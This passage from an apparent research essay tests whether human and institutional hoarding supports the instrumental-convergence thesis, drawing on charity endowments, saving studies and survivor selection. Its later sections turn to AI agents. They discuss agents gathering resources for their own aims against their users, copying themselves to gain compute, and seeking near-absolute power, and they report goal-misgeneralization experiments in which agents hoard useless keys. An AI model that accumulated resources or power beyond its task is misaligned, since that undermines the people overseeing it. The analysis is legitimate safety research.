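Core, Guay and Verdi (2006), in *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms*, asked the same question about a wider range of American charities. Their data covered 8,727 organisations between 1992 and 2001, mostly in health and education. The typical arts organisation held cash and investments worth about 16 months of spending, compared with about three months for the typical health organisation.

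The researchers first estimated how much each charity would normally hold, as economists do for companies. Charities with unpredictable income held more, while large charities and those that had been able to borrow held less, as we would expect if they were saving as a precaution. The researchers called anything above the estimate an "excess" endowment and then tried to explain it.

Of the charities that entered the top quarter for excess endowment, 62% were still there five years later, compared with 39% of companies with unusually large cash holdings. If the charities had been saving for a new building or programme, the excess should have disappeared once they had paid for it. Charities with a lasting excess didn't expand their programmes or buildings much faster than others. They spent a smaller share of their budgets on charitable work and paid their chief executives more.

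That looks like an agency problem, but there are other explanations. The model accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in endowments, so "excess" is a misleading name here, as it is for companies' cash. The model also includes investments that donors have forbidden the charity to spend, which could explain why the excess lasts so long. A charity with a large fund also has to pay someone to manage it.

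The results are also fragile. Calabrese and Gupta (2019), in *A Replication of "Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-profit Firms"*, reproduced the finding about higher pay, but when they changed the model to fit the theory better, excess endowments were associated with falling pay. In the revised model, charities with excess endowments also spent a larger share of their money on their programmes and expanded them faster. If a reasonable change to the method can make the same charities look careful rather than greedy, we can't learn much about their motives from these data.

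### The March of Dimes after polio

Single cases can show more about motives, because we can sometimes see an organisation's purpose disappear. In 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis to fight polio. It soon became known as the March of Dimes, after its fundraising campaign. It paid for Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine and organised the huge trial of 1954, and in April 1955 researchers announced that the vaccine worked. Polio cases in the United States fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957.

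The foundation had nearly achieved its goal, but it didn't close. In 1958 it announced that it would take up birth defects and, for a time, arthritis. It now works mainly on the health of mothers and babies.

The case seems to fit goal displacement well. The sociologist Robert Michels described the process in *Political Parties* (1911), arguing that Germany's Social Democrats had built a party organisation to transform society and then grown timid to protect the organisation. The March of Dimes had staff who wanted to keep their jobs, and a president, Basil O'Connor, who had run it from the start and stayed until 1972. On this reading, the charity needed a new disease to fight mainly to keep itself going.

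The rival reading is that the foundation had built something valuable and found another use for it. It had thousands of local chapters, volunteers who knew how to raise money, and experience directing medical research. If it had closed, anyone who wanted to fight birth defects would have had to build all this again. The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers before it chose its new cause. In *The Volunteers* (1957), he reported that many already saw it as more than a polio charity, and he wrote of a "succession of goals" where others might have seen goals being displaced.

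Whether the foundation outlived its purpose depends on whose goal we mean and how broadly we describe it. It did if the volunteers wanted to end polio, but if they wanted to protect children from disease, polio was only the first job. Almost any change seems consistent with the original goal if we describe that goal vaguely enough. Still, the broader reading seems better here, because a new medical cause used the foundation's particular skills and helped people other than its staff.

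The Townsend movement is a clearer example of displacement. Francis Townsend, a California doctor, built a mass movement in the 1930s to demand a $200 monthly pension for older Americans. After Social Security took away much of its appeal, the organisation lost most of its members. Sheldon Messinger reported in 1955 that it had turned to activities including social events and vitamin sales. The vitamin sales raised money and kept the clubs going but did not advance the campaign for a pension.

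### Working for more chocolate than one can eat

With individuals, psychologists can decide in advance what the reward is good for. Hsee and colleagues (2013), in *Overearning*, did this with chocolate.

According to the researchers' description, quoted in Bownds (2013), each participant sat alone at a computer with a headset. For five minutes they could listen to pleasant music, which stood for leisure, or press a key to hear an unpleasant noise, which stood for work. Hearing the noise enough times earned them a chocolate. They could eat their chocolates only in a second five-minute period. As Chicago Booth's *Why You're Working Too Hard* explains, they knew they couldn't take leftovers home. "High earners" had to hear the noise 20 times for each chocolate, and "low earners" 120 times.

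According to HuffPost, high earners expected to eat an average of 3.75 chocolates. They earned 10.74 and ate 4.26. They therefore heard the noise about 215 times, about 130 of them for chocolates they did not eat.

This chocolate had no obvious other use, since participants couldn't save it, sell it or give it to their children. Uncertainty about their appetite might explain one or two spare pieces, but probably not six.

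This doesn't show that they had come to want chocolate for its own sake, though. High and low earners listened to the noise for about the same time, and low earners ended up with fewer chocolates than they expected to be able to eat. If people were greedy for chocolate, we would expect the low earners to have worked for at least as much as they could eat. The researchers call the behaviour "mindless accumulation" and suggest that people work until they feel tired, not until they have enough. People with this habit will earn too much when pay is high and too little when it is low. Their goal hasn't changed, but they aren't checking their progress towards it.

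The experiments with reminders and limits support this. Big Think reports that people earned less of the surplus when researchers first had them think about how much they would need. In another experiment, participants earned a chocolate for every 10 noises and saw a message when they had 12, which for half of them said they couldn't earn any more. The limit made people happier, although it only took away an option and anyone who really wanted a pile of chocolate should have resented it.

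Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues used a similar task in *When enough is not enough* (2020) and found that people who scored higher on a test of greed overearned more, so habit may not fully explain overearning. But a five-minute task with nothing else to do is very different from a career, where someone who earns too much over thirty years has plenty of time to notice and other people to point it out.

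### Why the rich and the old keep so much

Many rich people save a larger share of their income than other people do, and die with most of their wealth. The simplest economic model of saving, in which people save while they work and spend the money after they retire, doesn't explain this. Saving for emergencies can't explain it either, because someone with $500 million could already cover any plausible bill.

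In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (1998), the economist Christopher Carroll proposes that wealth gives rich people something directly, apart from what they buy with it. They may enjoy the wealth itself, or the power and status that come with it. In his model, a person's satisfaction depends both on what they consume, c, and on the wealth they keep, w. Here is a simple version with invented numbers:

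satisfaction = −1/c + ln(w + 9)

One more unit of consumption adds about 1/c² to the person's utility, and one more unit of wealth adds about 1/(w + 9). The person does best when these are equal, which means w = c² − 9. Someone with 3 units spends them all, because they need the consumption more. Someone with 11 spends 4 and keeps 7, and someone with 101 spends 10 and keeps 91. Richer people keep a larger share even if their preferences are the same, because the value of extra consumption falls faster than the value of extra wealth.

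The model fits rich people's saving well, but w could stand for almost anything. It fits a miser, a tycoon who likes to be obeyed and a grandmother who wants to leave money to her family, and we can't tell them apart by how much they save.

Medical bills in old age may explain why people hold on to less extraordinary fortunes, even if they have no taste for wealth itself. In *Why Do the Elderly Save?*, De Nardi, French and Jones (2010) studied single Americans aged 70 and over, who often keep much of their savings until very late in life. They estimated that average out-of-pocket medical spending rises from about $1,100 a year at age 75 to $9,200 at 95. At 95, people in the top fifth by income pay about $15,800, compared with about $1,700 in the bottom fifth. Richer people also tend to live longer, so they are more likely to face these bills.

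The researchers then built a model of how people with these risks would save. It matched the behaviour of many better-off old people, who keep money in case they live to 98 and need a nursing home. When the researchers removed medical costs from the model, the simulated people spent their savings much faster. Poorer people have less reason to save, because Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with little money, pays for their care once their own money runs out. A woman who dies with $300,000 in her account may have been insuring herself against a long illness she never had, even if her heir thinks she had forgotten how to enjoy herself.

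She may also have wanted the heir to have it. Bequests make the motive harder to identify, because the same money can pay for a nursing home if the aunt needs one and go to her family if she doesn't. Michael Hurd found in 1987 that retired Americans with children spent their savings no more slowly than those without. That counts against leaving money to children as the main reason for saving, though people without children can also leave money to nieces, churches and universities.

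Wojciech Kopczuk's *Bequest and Tax Planning* (2007) provides a better test, using the estate tax returns of rich Americans. A person who dies suddenly has no time to rearrange their affairs, while someone with a long final illness can make gifts and reduce the tax their heirs will pay. Kopczuk estimated that an illness lasting months or years reduced the reported estate by 15% to 20%. So these people did care who got their money and how much of it went in tax, but they waited until they were dying to make many arrangements they could have made earlier. Kopczuk concludes that the wish to hold on to wealth while alive outweighed the wish to pass it on with less tax.

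This is some of the best evidence that rich people value having money apart from what they will do with it, but it isn't conclusive. Someone who gives a business to their children also gives up control of it, and may lose some of the children's attention. Few people like planning for their own death, and a long illness makes that planning hard to put off.

### Foundations that spend everything

Some people give away nearly all of their fortune. Chuck Feeney made his from duty-free shops and in 1984 secretly transferred almost all of his share of the business to what became the Atlantic Philanthropies. The foundation gave away about $8 billion, made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020. Feeney, who died in 2023, lived in a rented flat in San Francisco.

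In May 2025, Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would close on 31 December 2045, after spending about $200 billion over twenty years. It had earlier planned to continue for decades after his death. Gates said he would give it virtually all of his wealth. The closure is still only a plan, and a later board could find reasons to change it. But the foundation has raised its yearly budget to about $9 billion and said it will cut up to 500 jobs by 2030, which an organisation that put its own growth first would not do.

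Feeney and Gates gathered enormous resources and then used them for their goals, as instrumental convergence predicts. Their cases also show that people who gather so much don't always come to love the money, and that some can find a good time to stop.

Delaying grants can make sense for a foundation. If its investments grow by 5% a year after inflation, $100 today becomes about $265 in twenty years. But a child who doesn't catch malaria today can grow up, earn money and look after others, and it may cost more to reach such children later. The foundation should wait only if its money grows faster than the value of helping early. People who agree on the facts could still disagree about which will grow faster, because nobody knows how the next twenty years will go.

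That uncertainty doesn't explain why so many foundations never plan to close. Hansmann observes that very few founders of large American foundations forbade the trustees to spend the capital, yet most trustees behave as if they had. A university might protect its endowment to encourage other donors, but a typical private foundation has already received its only gift. Feeney and Gates were alive to decide that their foundations would close, and neither needed a job there, whereas trustees and staff who inherit a fund would lose their positions by closing it.

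### Changed goals and overlooked uses

Most of these hoards have a use that is easy to miss. Old people save in case of a long illness, colleges save to compete for rank, and Harvard could borrow cheaply because it had savings it did not spend. These cases support Goal Pursuit, though the holders would rather not advertise many of these uses. Colleges, for example, do not list a higher ranking as a goal in their mission statements.

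Rosen and Sappington dispute that university presidents protect the endowments they inherited. If presidents do, they are probably looking after their own reputations. A retired politician who keeps a campaign account for years may have a similar private reason, or none. By contrast, participants in the chocolate experiments still wanted chocolate only to eat, but they were not in the habit of asking whether they had enough.

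The best candidates for a real change of goal are rich people who hold on to their money until they are dying and foundations whose trustees treat money they are free to spend as untouchable. In both cases the holder gives up very little. A billionaire who keeps another $100 million doesn't go without anything, and trustees don't fall ill when their foundation delays a grant. When holders give up so little, it is hard to tell whether they are attached to the money or just haven't got round to parting with it. We would expect people who have come to love money in Mill's sense to keep it even if that meant serious personal sacrifice, and there is much less evidence of that.

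Following foundations as the last people who knew the founder retire could show whether trustees are keeping the money for a purpose or preserving it for its own sake. If they have a purpose, they should be able to name the kind of opportunity they are waiting for and spend heavily when it comes. If they are preserving the fund for its own sake, spending should stay close to the 5% a year that American law requires, whatever happens in the world.

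## How survival and attention shape the record

Harvard survived, so Hansmann could ask why its endowment was so large. A college that spent every gift as it arrived and closed in its first bad decade left no endowment to study, and few historians write about it. If organisations with reserves last longer than those without, most old organisations will have reserves, even if nobody had a good reason for building them up.

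### Alchian's argument about survivors

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms cannot simply choose whatever will bring the most profit, as economists often assume, because nobody knows the future. One plan may offer a higher average profit and another a smaller chance of disaster, and it makes no sense to ask which is the maximum. He suggested looking at what happens to firms instead of how they decide, because the firms that survive are those that make a profit, however well or badly their owners reasoned.

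Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long everyone still moving is on that road. An onlooker might admire their foresight, although they were only lucky. If the stations moved to another road, the pattern of traffic would change even though no traveller had changed route.

He didn't believe that business people act at random. He left foresight out to see how much competition could do without it, then added it back in the modest form of imitation and trial and error.

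Long survival is poor evidence of skill for the same reason. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if their heirs continued the game, about a dozen would remain after a thousand years. Someone who met only those families might well credit them with skill. Alchian concludes that we can't judge from a business's age how much luck contributed unless we know how many businesses started.

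### Reserves that nobody reasoned about

Suppose that 1,000 charities open in the same year. The founders of 100 of them happen to be thrifty and build up a reserve, while the other 900 spend whatever comes in. Each charity has a one in ten chance of a bad year. A bad year always closes a spendthrift charity but closes a thrifty one only one time in five, so 90% of the spendthrift charities and 98% of the thrifty ones survive each year. (All these numbers are invented.)

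| Years since opening | Thrifty charities left | Spendthrift charities left | Thrifty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 10 | 82 | 314 | 21% |
| 20 | 67 | 109 | 38% |
| 30 | 55 | 38 | 59% |
| 50 | 36 | 5 | 89% |

After fifty years, nearly nine in ten of the surviving charities have reserves, although no charity has changed its policy. The directors' reasoning didn't produce this pattern, though they would probably give sensible reasons for saving if asked, and those reasons might be true.

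The effect is weaker when new charities keep opening. If the same number open every year and one founder in ten is thrifty, the thrifty share of all charities settles at about 36%, because thrifty charities last 50 years on average and the others last 10. Selection should therefore show up most clearly among old organisations.

Selection can't explain why an individual's saving changes, as it did for East German workers after unification and members of Congress after easy races. It is a much better explanation of why the oldest universities and churches are rich.

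### Why survivors may hold more than they need

The economist Milton Friedman used competition to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits, on the grounds that firms which don't will eventually go under. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, a firm's earnings rise and fall at random, and its owner decides how much to withdraw. The firm's capital at time t is

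Y(t) = y + X(t) − W(t)

where y is the capital it started with, X(t) is what it has earned so far and W(t) is what the owner has taken out. The firm fails when Y(t) reaches zero.

An owner who wants to maximize the value of their withdrawals leaves money in the firm until its capital reaches a critical level, then withdraws everything above it. Each extra pound in the firm earns less than the one before, so beyond that level it is worth more to the owner withdrawn. But this caps the firm's capital, so a long enough run of losses can always ruin it, and given unlimited time one almost certainly will. If the chance of such a run were 1% a year, the firm would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries.

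If an owner withdraws less than the firm earns on average, the firm's capital keeps growing and the firm has some chance of surviving forever. After a very long time, practically all the surviving firms will therefore belong to owners who kept more capital in them than was best for the owners. Selection can produce this surplus beyond need even though careful reasoning about the owner's goals would not.

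Dutta and Radner's result requires founders with varied habits and investors willing to back some who don't maximise profits. It also leaves out takeovers, which they say might or might not change it. A listed company with a lot of cash can attract a buyer, so takeovers may remove some of the hoarders from the stock market.

People also hoard in laboratory experiments, which are too short for selection to operate. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, participants managed a cash reserve that rose and fell at random, and they earned whatever they withdrew. When the most profitable policy carried a high risk of bankruptcy, they persistently kept more cash than that policy required. The design ruled out ordinary dislike of risk as an explanation, and the pattern of their adjustments pointed to a bias towards survival.

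So people do sometimes choose to hoard. This doesn't quite fit Bostrom's argument, because the extra cash reduced the participants' expected earnings, and the goal of the game was to earn money. They may have treated survival as an end in itself, or they may have brought a habit from ordinary life, where going bankrupt is worse than losing a game.

### What selection does for each side

Survival effects help critics of the convergence thesis more obviously than its supporters. If reserves are common because organisations without them close, then finding reserves in a hundred old organisations is little evidence of what any of them was trying to do. A bad year can close a church as easily as a shipping line, so the survivors would tend to hold reserves whatever their goals, and this would look like convergence.

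Defenders can reply that people worried about accumulation should also care about selection, because it can produce accumulation without any reasoning. Suppose a company runs a thousand trading programs, shuts down each one that runs out of money and makes copies of the rest. Programs that keep large balances would become more common, even if nobody designed them to and none of them plans ahead. AI systems could accumulate resources this way even if Bostrom were wrong about what intelligent agents conclude from their goals.

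How likely selection is to favour hoarding depends on who does the selecting. Alchian points out that how common a behaviour becomes depends on how often somebody tries it and how well it then survives. If developers keep the systems that finish a task most cheaply, they will replace a program that holds computing power it doesn't use. Their selection favours hoarding only where it helps a system meet their standard.

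### Whether government agencies live for ever

Selection can shape a population only if some of its members disappear. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) undercounted how many US federal agencies did, because it covered only those that existed in 1923 or 1973 and so missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Kaufman admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity". Of the agencies in his study that existed in 1923, only 15% had gone by 1973 (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, 2010), which seemed to support the common claim that government agencies never disappear.

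Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by following 426 federal agencies from their creation, all in 1946 or later. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. That is 59%, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports, although Lewis prints 62%. Boin and his co-authors found similar mortality among 63 organisations from Franklin Roosevelt's first term. More than half lasted 12 years or less, and 16 still existed in 2007.

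These counts somewhat exaggerate how much disappears. Lewis treats an agency as ended if it changes its name, location and functions, even if its staff carry on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. The end of the Bureau of Mines was more complete, because it lost its staff and most of its functions in 1995.

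Agencies do get terminated, but selection explains large budgets only if large budgets help agencies survive. Lewis found no clear sign that they do. Politics mattered more, with the yearly risk of termination about 67% higher when the president's party differed from that of the president in office when the agency began. The budget figures date from each agency's creation, so they don't show whether an agency that grows later becomes safer. *Why Perceived Size Matters for Agency Termination* (2016) argues that researchers find little effect of size because they measure budgets and ignore how large people think an agency is.

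Politicians may also keep an agency for reasons of their own. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, point out that closing one has the drawback of being irreversible. A politician who isn't sure whether an agency is failing therefore has a reason to wait. The agency can survive because of its option value to politicians, even if its officials do nothing to protect it.

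### Famous hoards and ordinary reserves

Lewis suggests that early agencies seem durable partly because we are more likely to remember those that still exist. Few people now remember the Grain Futures Administration, for example, which no longer exists. The record of charities has the same bias. The March of Dimes became a famous case because it continued after its campaign against polio had succeeded, while sociologists have less to write about a charity that finishes its work and closes.

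Press coverage can make hoarding look much more common than it is. Berkshire Hathaway's cash, for example, is well known because it is so unusual. Suppose one organisation in a hundred has an enormous hoard, and journalists are fifty times as likely to write about it as about each of the others. Hoarders would then make up about a third of the organisations in the news (50 out of every 149).

Most small firms have little cash. JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Cash is King* (2016) used bank records from 597,000 American firms to calculate "cash buffer days", the number of days a firm could pay its usual outgoings if no money came in. The median was 27 days in 2015. A quarter of the firms had fewer than 13, and a quarter had more than 62. JPMorgan Chase's *Small business snapshot* (2026) gives a median of 17.6 days for 2.1 million firms in 2025. The two samples follow different rules, so the lower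 median doesn't show that buffers have shrunk.

The 2025 sample includes only firms whose accounts stayed open all year, so it leaves out a firm that ran out of money and closed its account in March. Even with such firms excluded, the typical firm in the sample couldn't get through three weeks without income.

A small cash buffer in a business doesn't always mean that its owner has no savings. The 2016 study counted money that owners moved into their private savings as an outflow, so a restaurant with ten days of cash may belong to someone with a year's income saved privately.

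### Being unable to save and not wanting to

A family that saves nothing because rent and food take all its income is not evidence against Goal Pursuit, since it may badly want a reserve. If the same family had money to spare and no wish to keep any, it would be a counterexample, but we can't tell the two cases apart from a bank balance alone.

The Federal Reserve's latest household survey, *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), helps because it covers spare money as well as savings. Among adults with family incomes under $25,000, 29% said they never had money left at the end of the month, compared with 4% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. *Savings and Investments*, a chapter of the same report, shows that 21% of the poorer group and 75% of the richer group had set aside enough for three months of expenses, compared with 55% of all adults.

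Savings were even more closely related to having money left over. Of adults who always had money left at the end of the month, 86% had a three-month fund, compared with 13% of those who never had any left. This suggests that most people who can easily build a reserve do, and that most people without one can't. Carefulness with money may explain part of the relationship, because careful people both spend less each month and save more.

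The remaining 14% of people who always have money left over are the most likely not to want a reserve, though some of them may be paying off debts or own other things they could sell. Other people could save but would lose out if they did, because some American disability benefits have asset limits.

The survey's best-known question asks how people would pay an unexpected bill of $400. Sixty-three per cent would use cash or its equivalent, which includes a credit card they pay off at the next statement, and 12% couldn't pay at all. But 70% said they could cover a bill of at least $500 from savings alone. The Federal Reserve infers that some people with enough cash would still pay another way, perhaps to keep the cash for other expenses. Someone who has the cash but pays the bill off slowly on a credit card is paying interest to keep the option of spending that cash on something else.

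These figures support a modest version of Goal Pursuit, in which people who can afford it save a few months' money in case something goes wrong. Since the question stops at three months, it can't show whether they would keep saving without limit.

### How far one hoard should shift belief

Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that agents gather resources because resources help with their goals (the thesis) and that hoards come from habit, rules, managers' comfort or selection (its rivals). Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising such odds, is

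new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under the thesis ÷ chance of the evidence under its rivals)

The probabilities in these examples are invented. Suppose an institution is 80% likely to have a hoard if the thesis is true and 60% likely if its rivals are. Finding a hoard multiplies the odds of the thesis by 80/60, or about 1.33, which takes it from a probability of 50% to 57%. The hoard fits the thesis very well but barely raises its probability, because it also fits the rivals quite well. If selection makes hoards more common than the rivals would otherwise predict, raising the 60% to 75%, the thesis's probability rises only to 52%.

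If we pick an institution because it has a hoard, finding the hoard is not evidence for any theory. A researcher who starts from a list of the richest foundations will find large endowments whichever theory is true, so only what those foundations do next can be evidence.

Evidence against the thesis can be stronger. Suppose that if the thesis is true, holders are 10% likely to keep money that has no future use, and that if a rival is true, they are 40% likely to. Observing one such case would cut the odds of the thesis to a quarter of what they were, lowering a probability of 50% to 20%. It would take five independent ordinary hoards to cancel that out.

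But it is hard to be sure that money has no future use. Joseph Kennedy's old campaign account, for example, later helped his son. Suppose there is an even chance that the holder has a hidden use in mind, and that holders with such a use keep the money 80% of the time under the thesis and 60% of the time under its rivals. The overall chance of keeping it is then 45% under the thesis and 50% under its rivals. Seeing the money kept would lower the probability of the thesis only from 50% to 47%, so the evidence is much weaker unless we know the money is useless.

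### Why a hundred similar cases may count as one

Ten independent hoards, each multiplying the odds by 1.33, would raise a probability of 50% to about 95%. This calculation is right only if each case would still be surprising after we had learned about the others.

American multinationals that kept cash abroad before 2018 fail this condition. Once we know that one of them did so because of the tax on bringing profits home, we should expect others with foreign profits to do the same, whichever theory is true. If the second company is 95% likely to hoard under both the thesis and its rivals, its hoarding doesn't change the odds. After ten such companies, the probability is still about 57%, the same as after the first.

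Imitation also makes similar institutions less independent as evidence. Alchian thought that many business conventions began as copies of whatever successful firms seemed to be doing, partly because a manager who follows the usual rule has an excuse if things go wrong. If a hundred charities keep three months' spending in reserve because their accountants all recommend it, they provide roughly one piece of evidence, which may show how accountants give advice rather than how charities pursue their goals.

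Even institutions with different aims and advisers are good evidence only if researchers choose them before knowing how much each institution has saved, for example by including every organisation on a register of new organisations from a single year. The researchers would then need to trace the ones that closed, which is tedious because a charity that failed forty years ago has no website or staff to contact.

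## Whether the human evidence carries over to AI agents

Even a perfectly chosen sample of institutions would include only groups of people. A church and a shipping line have different aims, but whatever makes a bishop cautious with money may also make a shipowner cautious. An AI agent, a program that takes actions such as running code or spending money to complete a task, would be a more independent case. It also differs more from these institutions than they do from each other, so what we learn from them may not apply to it.

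### Differences between institutions and AI agents

People may want wealth and status partly because of how they evolved. AI agents have no such history, so they may gather less than human hoarding suggests. But evolution also gave people sympathy, boredom and a fear of making enemies, which limit how much they take. An AI agent could lack the desire for wealth and status, these restraints, or both.

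Tiredness is one of those restraints. The people who earned more chocolate than they could eat seem to have worked until they were tired. A program that followed the same rule would never stop, because it doesn't get tired. But it could compare what it has with what it needs after every step, which those people didn't usually do.

Conflict between members of an institution causes some human hoarding, as when managers keep cash that shareholders want. A single AI agent has no managers, so this cause does not apply. But conflict also limits what companies can achieve, and Yudkowsky argues that an agent working with copies of itself might not have this limit. The agent could still have an agency problem with its user if it gathers resources for its own aims rather than the user's.

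Greater ability gives AI agents, like institutions, new uses for resources but less need for a reserve. Grace's objection that corporations haven't taken over the world is weaker if AI agents turn out to be far more capable than corporations.

A company that steals risks prosecution, but an agent can't go to prison, so the law restrains it mainly through the people who run it. Those people can give it a spending limit it can't exceed, which is more control than regulators have over most companies. Competition makes companies save in case a rival attacks, although it also stops any one of them from taking everything. An agent without serious rivals would have less need for a reserve, but it would also meet less resistance if it tried to acquire more resources.

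An agent's time horizon probably matters most at present. Many agents work on one task for minutes or days and then stop, so they have little reason to save resources beyond that point, like a government agency whose budget expires at the end of the year. An agent with the permanent job of keeping a company's computers running has more reason to save, as a university does.

The ability to be copied weakens one reason for an AI agent to save resources, but gives it another reason to acquire them. If an operator can restore an agent from a backup, a disaster harms it less than bankruptcy harms a charity. But a charity that doubles its budget has to find and train staff, whereas an agent with twice the computing power can start a second copy of itself almost at once. Some tasks limit how many copies are useful. If the job is to check 1,000 contracts and each copy checks one, more than 1,000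 copies would not help. An open-ended research project may have no such limit. A habit of accumulating resources can also spread by selection if operators copy the agents that have it.

### Habits learned from human text

Most current agents are built on language models, which learn by predicting enormous amounts of human-written text. This link to human behavior could matter more than any of these differences, because the text describes many savers, misers, ambitious founders and people who were content with little. A model could learn any of these patterns without the evolutionary history behind them, and without inferring that money would help with its task.

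If language models save resources because they learned to from human text, human behaviour is a better guide to AI behaviour than the differences between people and AI agents suggest, and studying people may be the best way to forecast what today's agents will do. But AI behaviour is then weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, because a model that copies people is not an independent case. The best evidence for convergence would come from an agent that had never seen human text.

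Developers also train models to follow instructions and avoid harm, which may strengthen the restraint that models learn from human text and weaken the ambition. Thorstad notes that GPT-4o, given the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. Like its answer about keys, this refusal is only weak evidence of what the model would do.

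### Tarsney's analysis of power

Tarsney asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew almost nothing about its final goals. Tarsney assumes that the agent cares about something and chooses whatever has the highest expected value for it, and that we have no reason to think it prefers one outcome to another. In this analysis, an option gives the agent more power if it lets the agent choose from a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

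Sometimes one option includes everything another offers and more. A charity that receives £1 million with no conditions can still do whatever it could do before, because it can leave the money in the bank. Tarsney proves that an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the wider option than the narrower one. If the wider option extends the agent's control in every direction, any agent that cares about the outcome will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a tiny risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power could have this effect, but admits that the claim that they help with every goal is somewhat idealised.

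So power is a convergent instrumental goal in a precise sense. But real options can rarely be ranked this way, because taking one usually means giving up something that another offered. Tarsney also compares options that lead to different outcomes, by swapping the outcomes' labels much as Turner and colleagues do. This ranks more pairs but still leaves many unranked.

Here is a small version of Tarsney's example. There are four possible outcomes and two options:

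1. The agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely.
2. The agent can give any one outcome a chance of 1/2, and each of the others then has a chance of 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. The first option lets it rule out the bad outcome, for an expected value of 1, while the second gives it only 5/6. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. For this agent, the first option is worth 1/3 and the second 1/2. Both options give an agent some control, but we can't say which gives it more power without knowing what sort of goals it has.

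Institutions face similar choices. A pension fund that mainly wants to avoid ruin might pay for insurance, while a laboratory that wants one great discovery might put all its money into a risky project. Both would gain control over what matters to them, but they would build up different reserves.

The problem nearly disappears for an agent that could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other option can serve any set of goals better, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. The prediction that agents will seek power is therefore stronger for agents with a good chance of getting nearly absolute power.

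Even then, an agent might not try for near-absolute power. Suppose it values success at 0.99 and failure at 0. If it values its present prospects at 0.5, it should try only if its chance of success is above about 51%. If it values them at 0.9, it needs a chance above about 91%. This may be why a comfortable billionaire doesn't try to overthrow the government, and an AI agent whose goals are already going well might hold back for the same reason.

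Almost no institution has been able to choose whether to take control of the world. A charity that stops saving once it can cover three months' expenses was never close to having that control, so its restraint is weak evidence about how an agent that is close would behave. Its saving is equally weak evidence, because a reserve against a bad year is very different from control over everybody else. We have observed institutions in what Tarsney calls a multipolar world, where there are many powerful agents and anyone who seeks dominance stands to lose a lot.

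Dictators come closer to absolute power than ordinary institutions do, but people who don't want power seldom become dictators, so they are a selected group. Following ordinary institutions whose prospects suddenly improve would be more informative. A company that took greater risks to win the last tenth of a market than to win any earlier tenth would fit Tarsney's prediction, although controlling one market is still far from absolute power.

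Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other, so predicting that they will gather resources is different from predicting that they will disempower others.

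### The agent that collected too many keys

The key-collecting agent that Thorstad discusses controlled a mouse in a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained it to move the mouse through mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and nothing for collecting keys.

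The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The researchers then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. It routinely went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

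This resembles Mill's account of how people come to want money for itself. But Mill's miser has seen money spent for years and could explain what it is for, whereas this agent had never seen a maze with spare keys. Langosco and colleagues make a closer comparison with evolution, which in effect selected people for having descendants and produced people who want rich food.

We couldn't have discovered the problem by watching the agent in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reuses the game and points out that in most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for themselves behaves almost like one that wants only chests. The two agents behave differently when there are 10 keys and 3 chests. Similarly, until a politician's last election is over, their campaign fund doesn't show whether they value the money for itself or only for winning elections.

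The habit might be easy to prevent. In another game, the same researchers trained agents to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level, and the agents usually ran to the end even when the coin was somewhere else. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made this much less common. The researchers didn't try a similar change in the game with spare keys.

Thorstad argues that such failures should become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model, cross a grid in as few steps as possible. The prompt explained that keys open doors, but one version of the grid had a key and no door.

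The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, it took the key in 67.3% of runs. If it were indifferent to the key and had no other reason to prefer one route, it would probably take the key about half the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often with the key on that grid (71.4%) than without it (75.5%).

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It would have picked up this association from people, and the prompt's long explanation of keys may have strengthened it. Thorstad is mostly right about this model, since it left the useless key alone in 83% of runs when fetching it required a detour. But it collected the key in the other 17%, even though it had information about what keys are for.

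### What models write about instrumental goals

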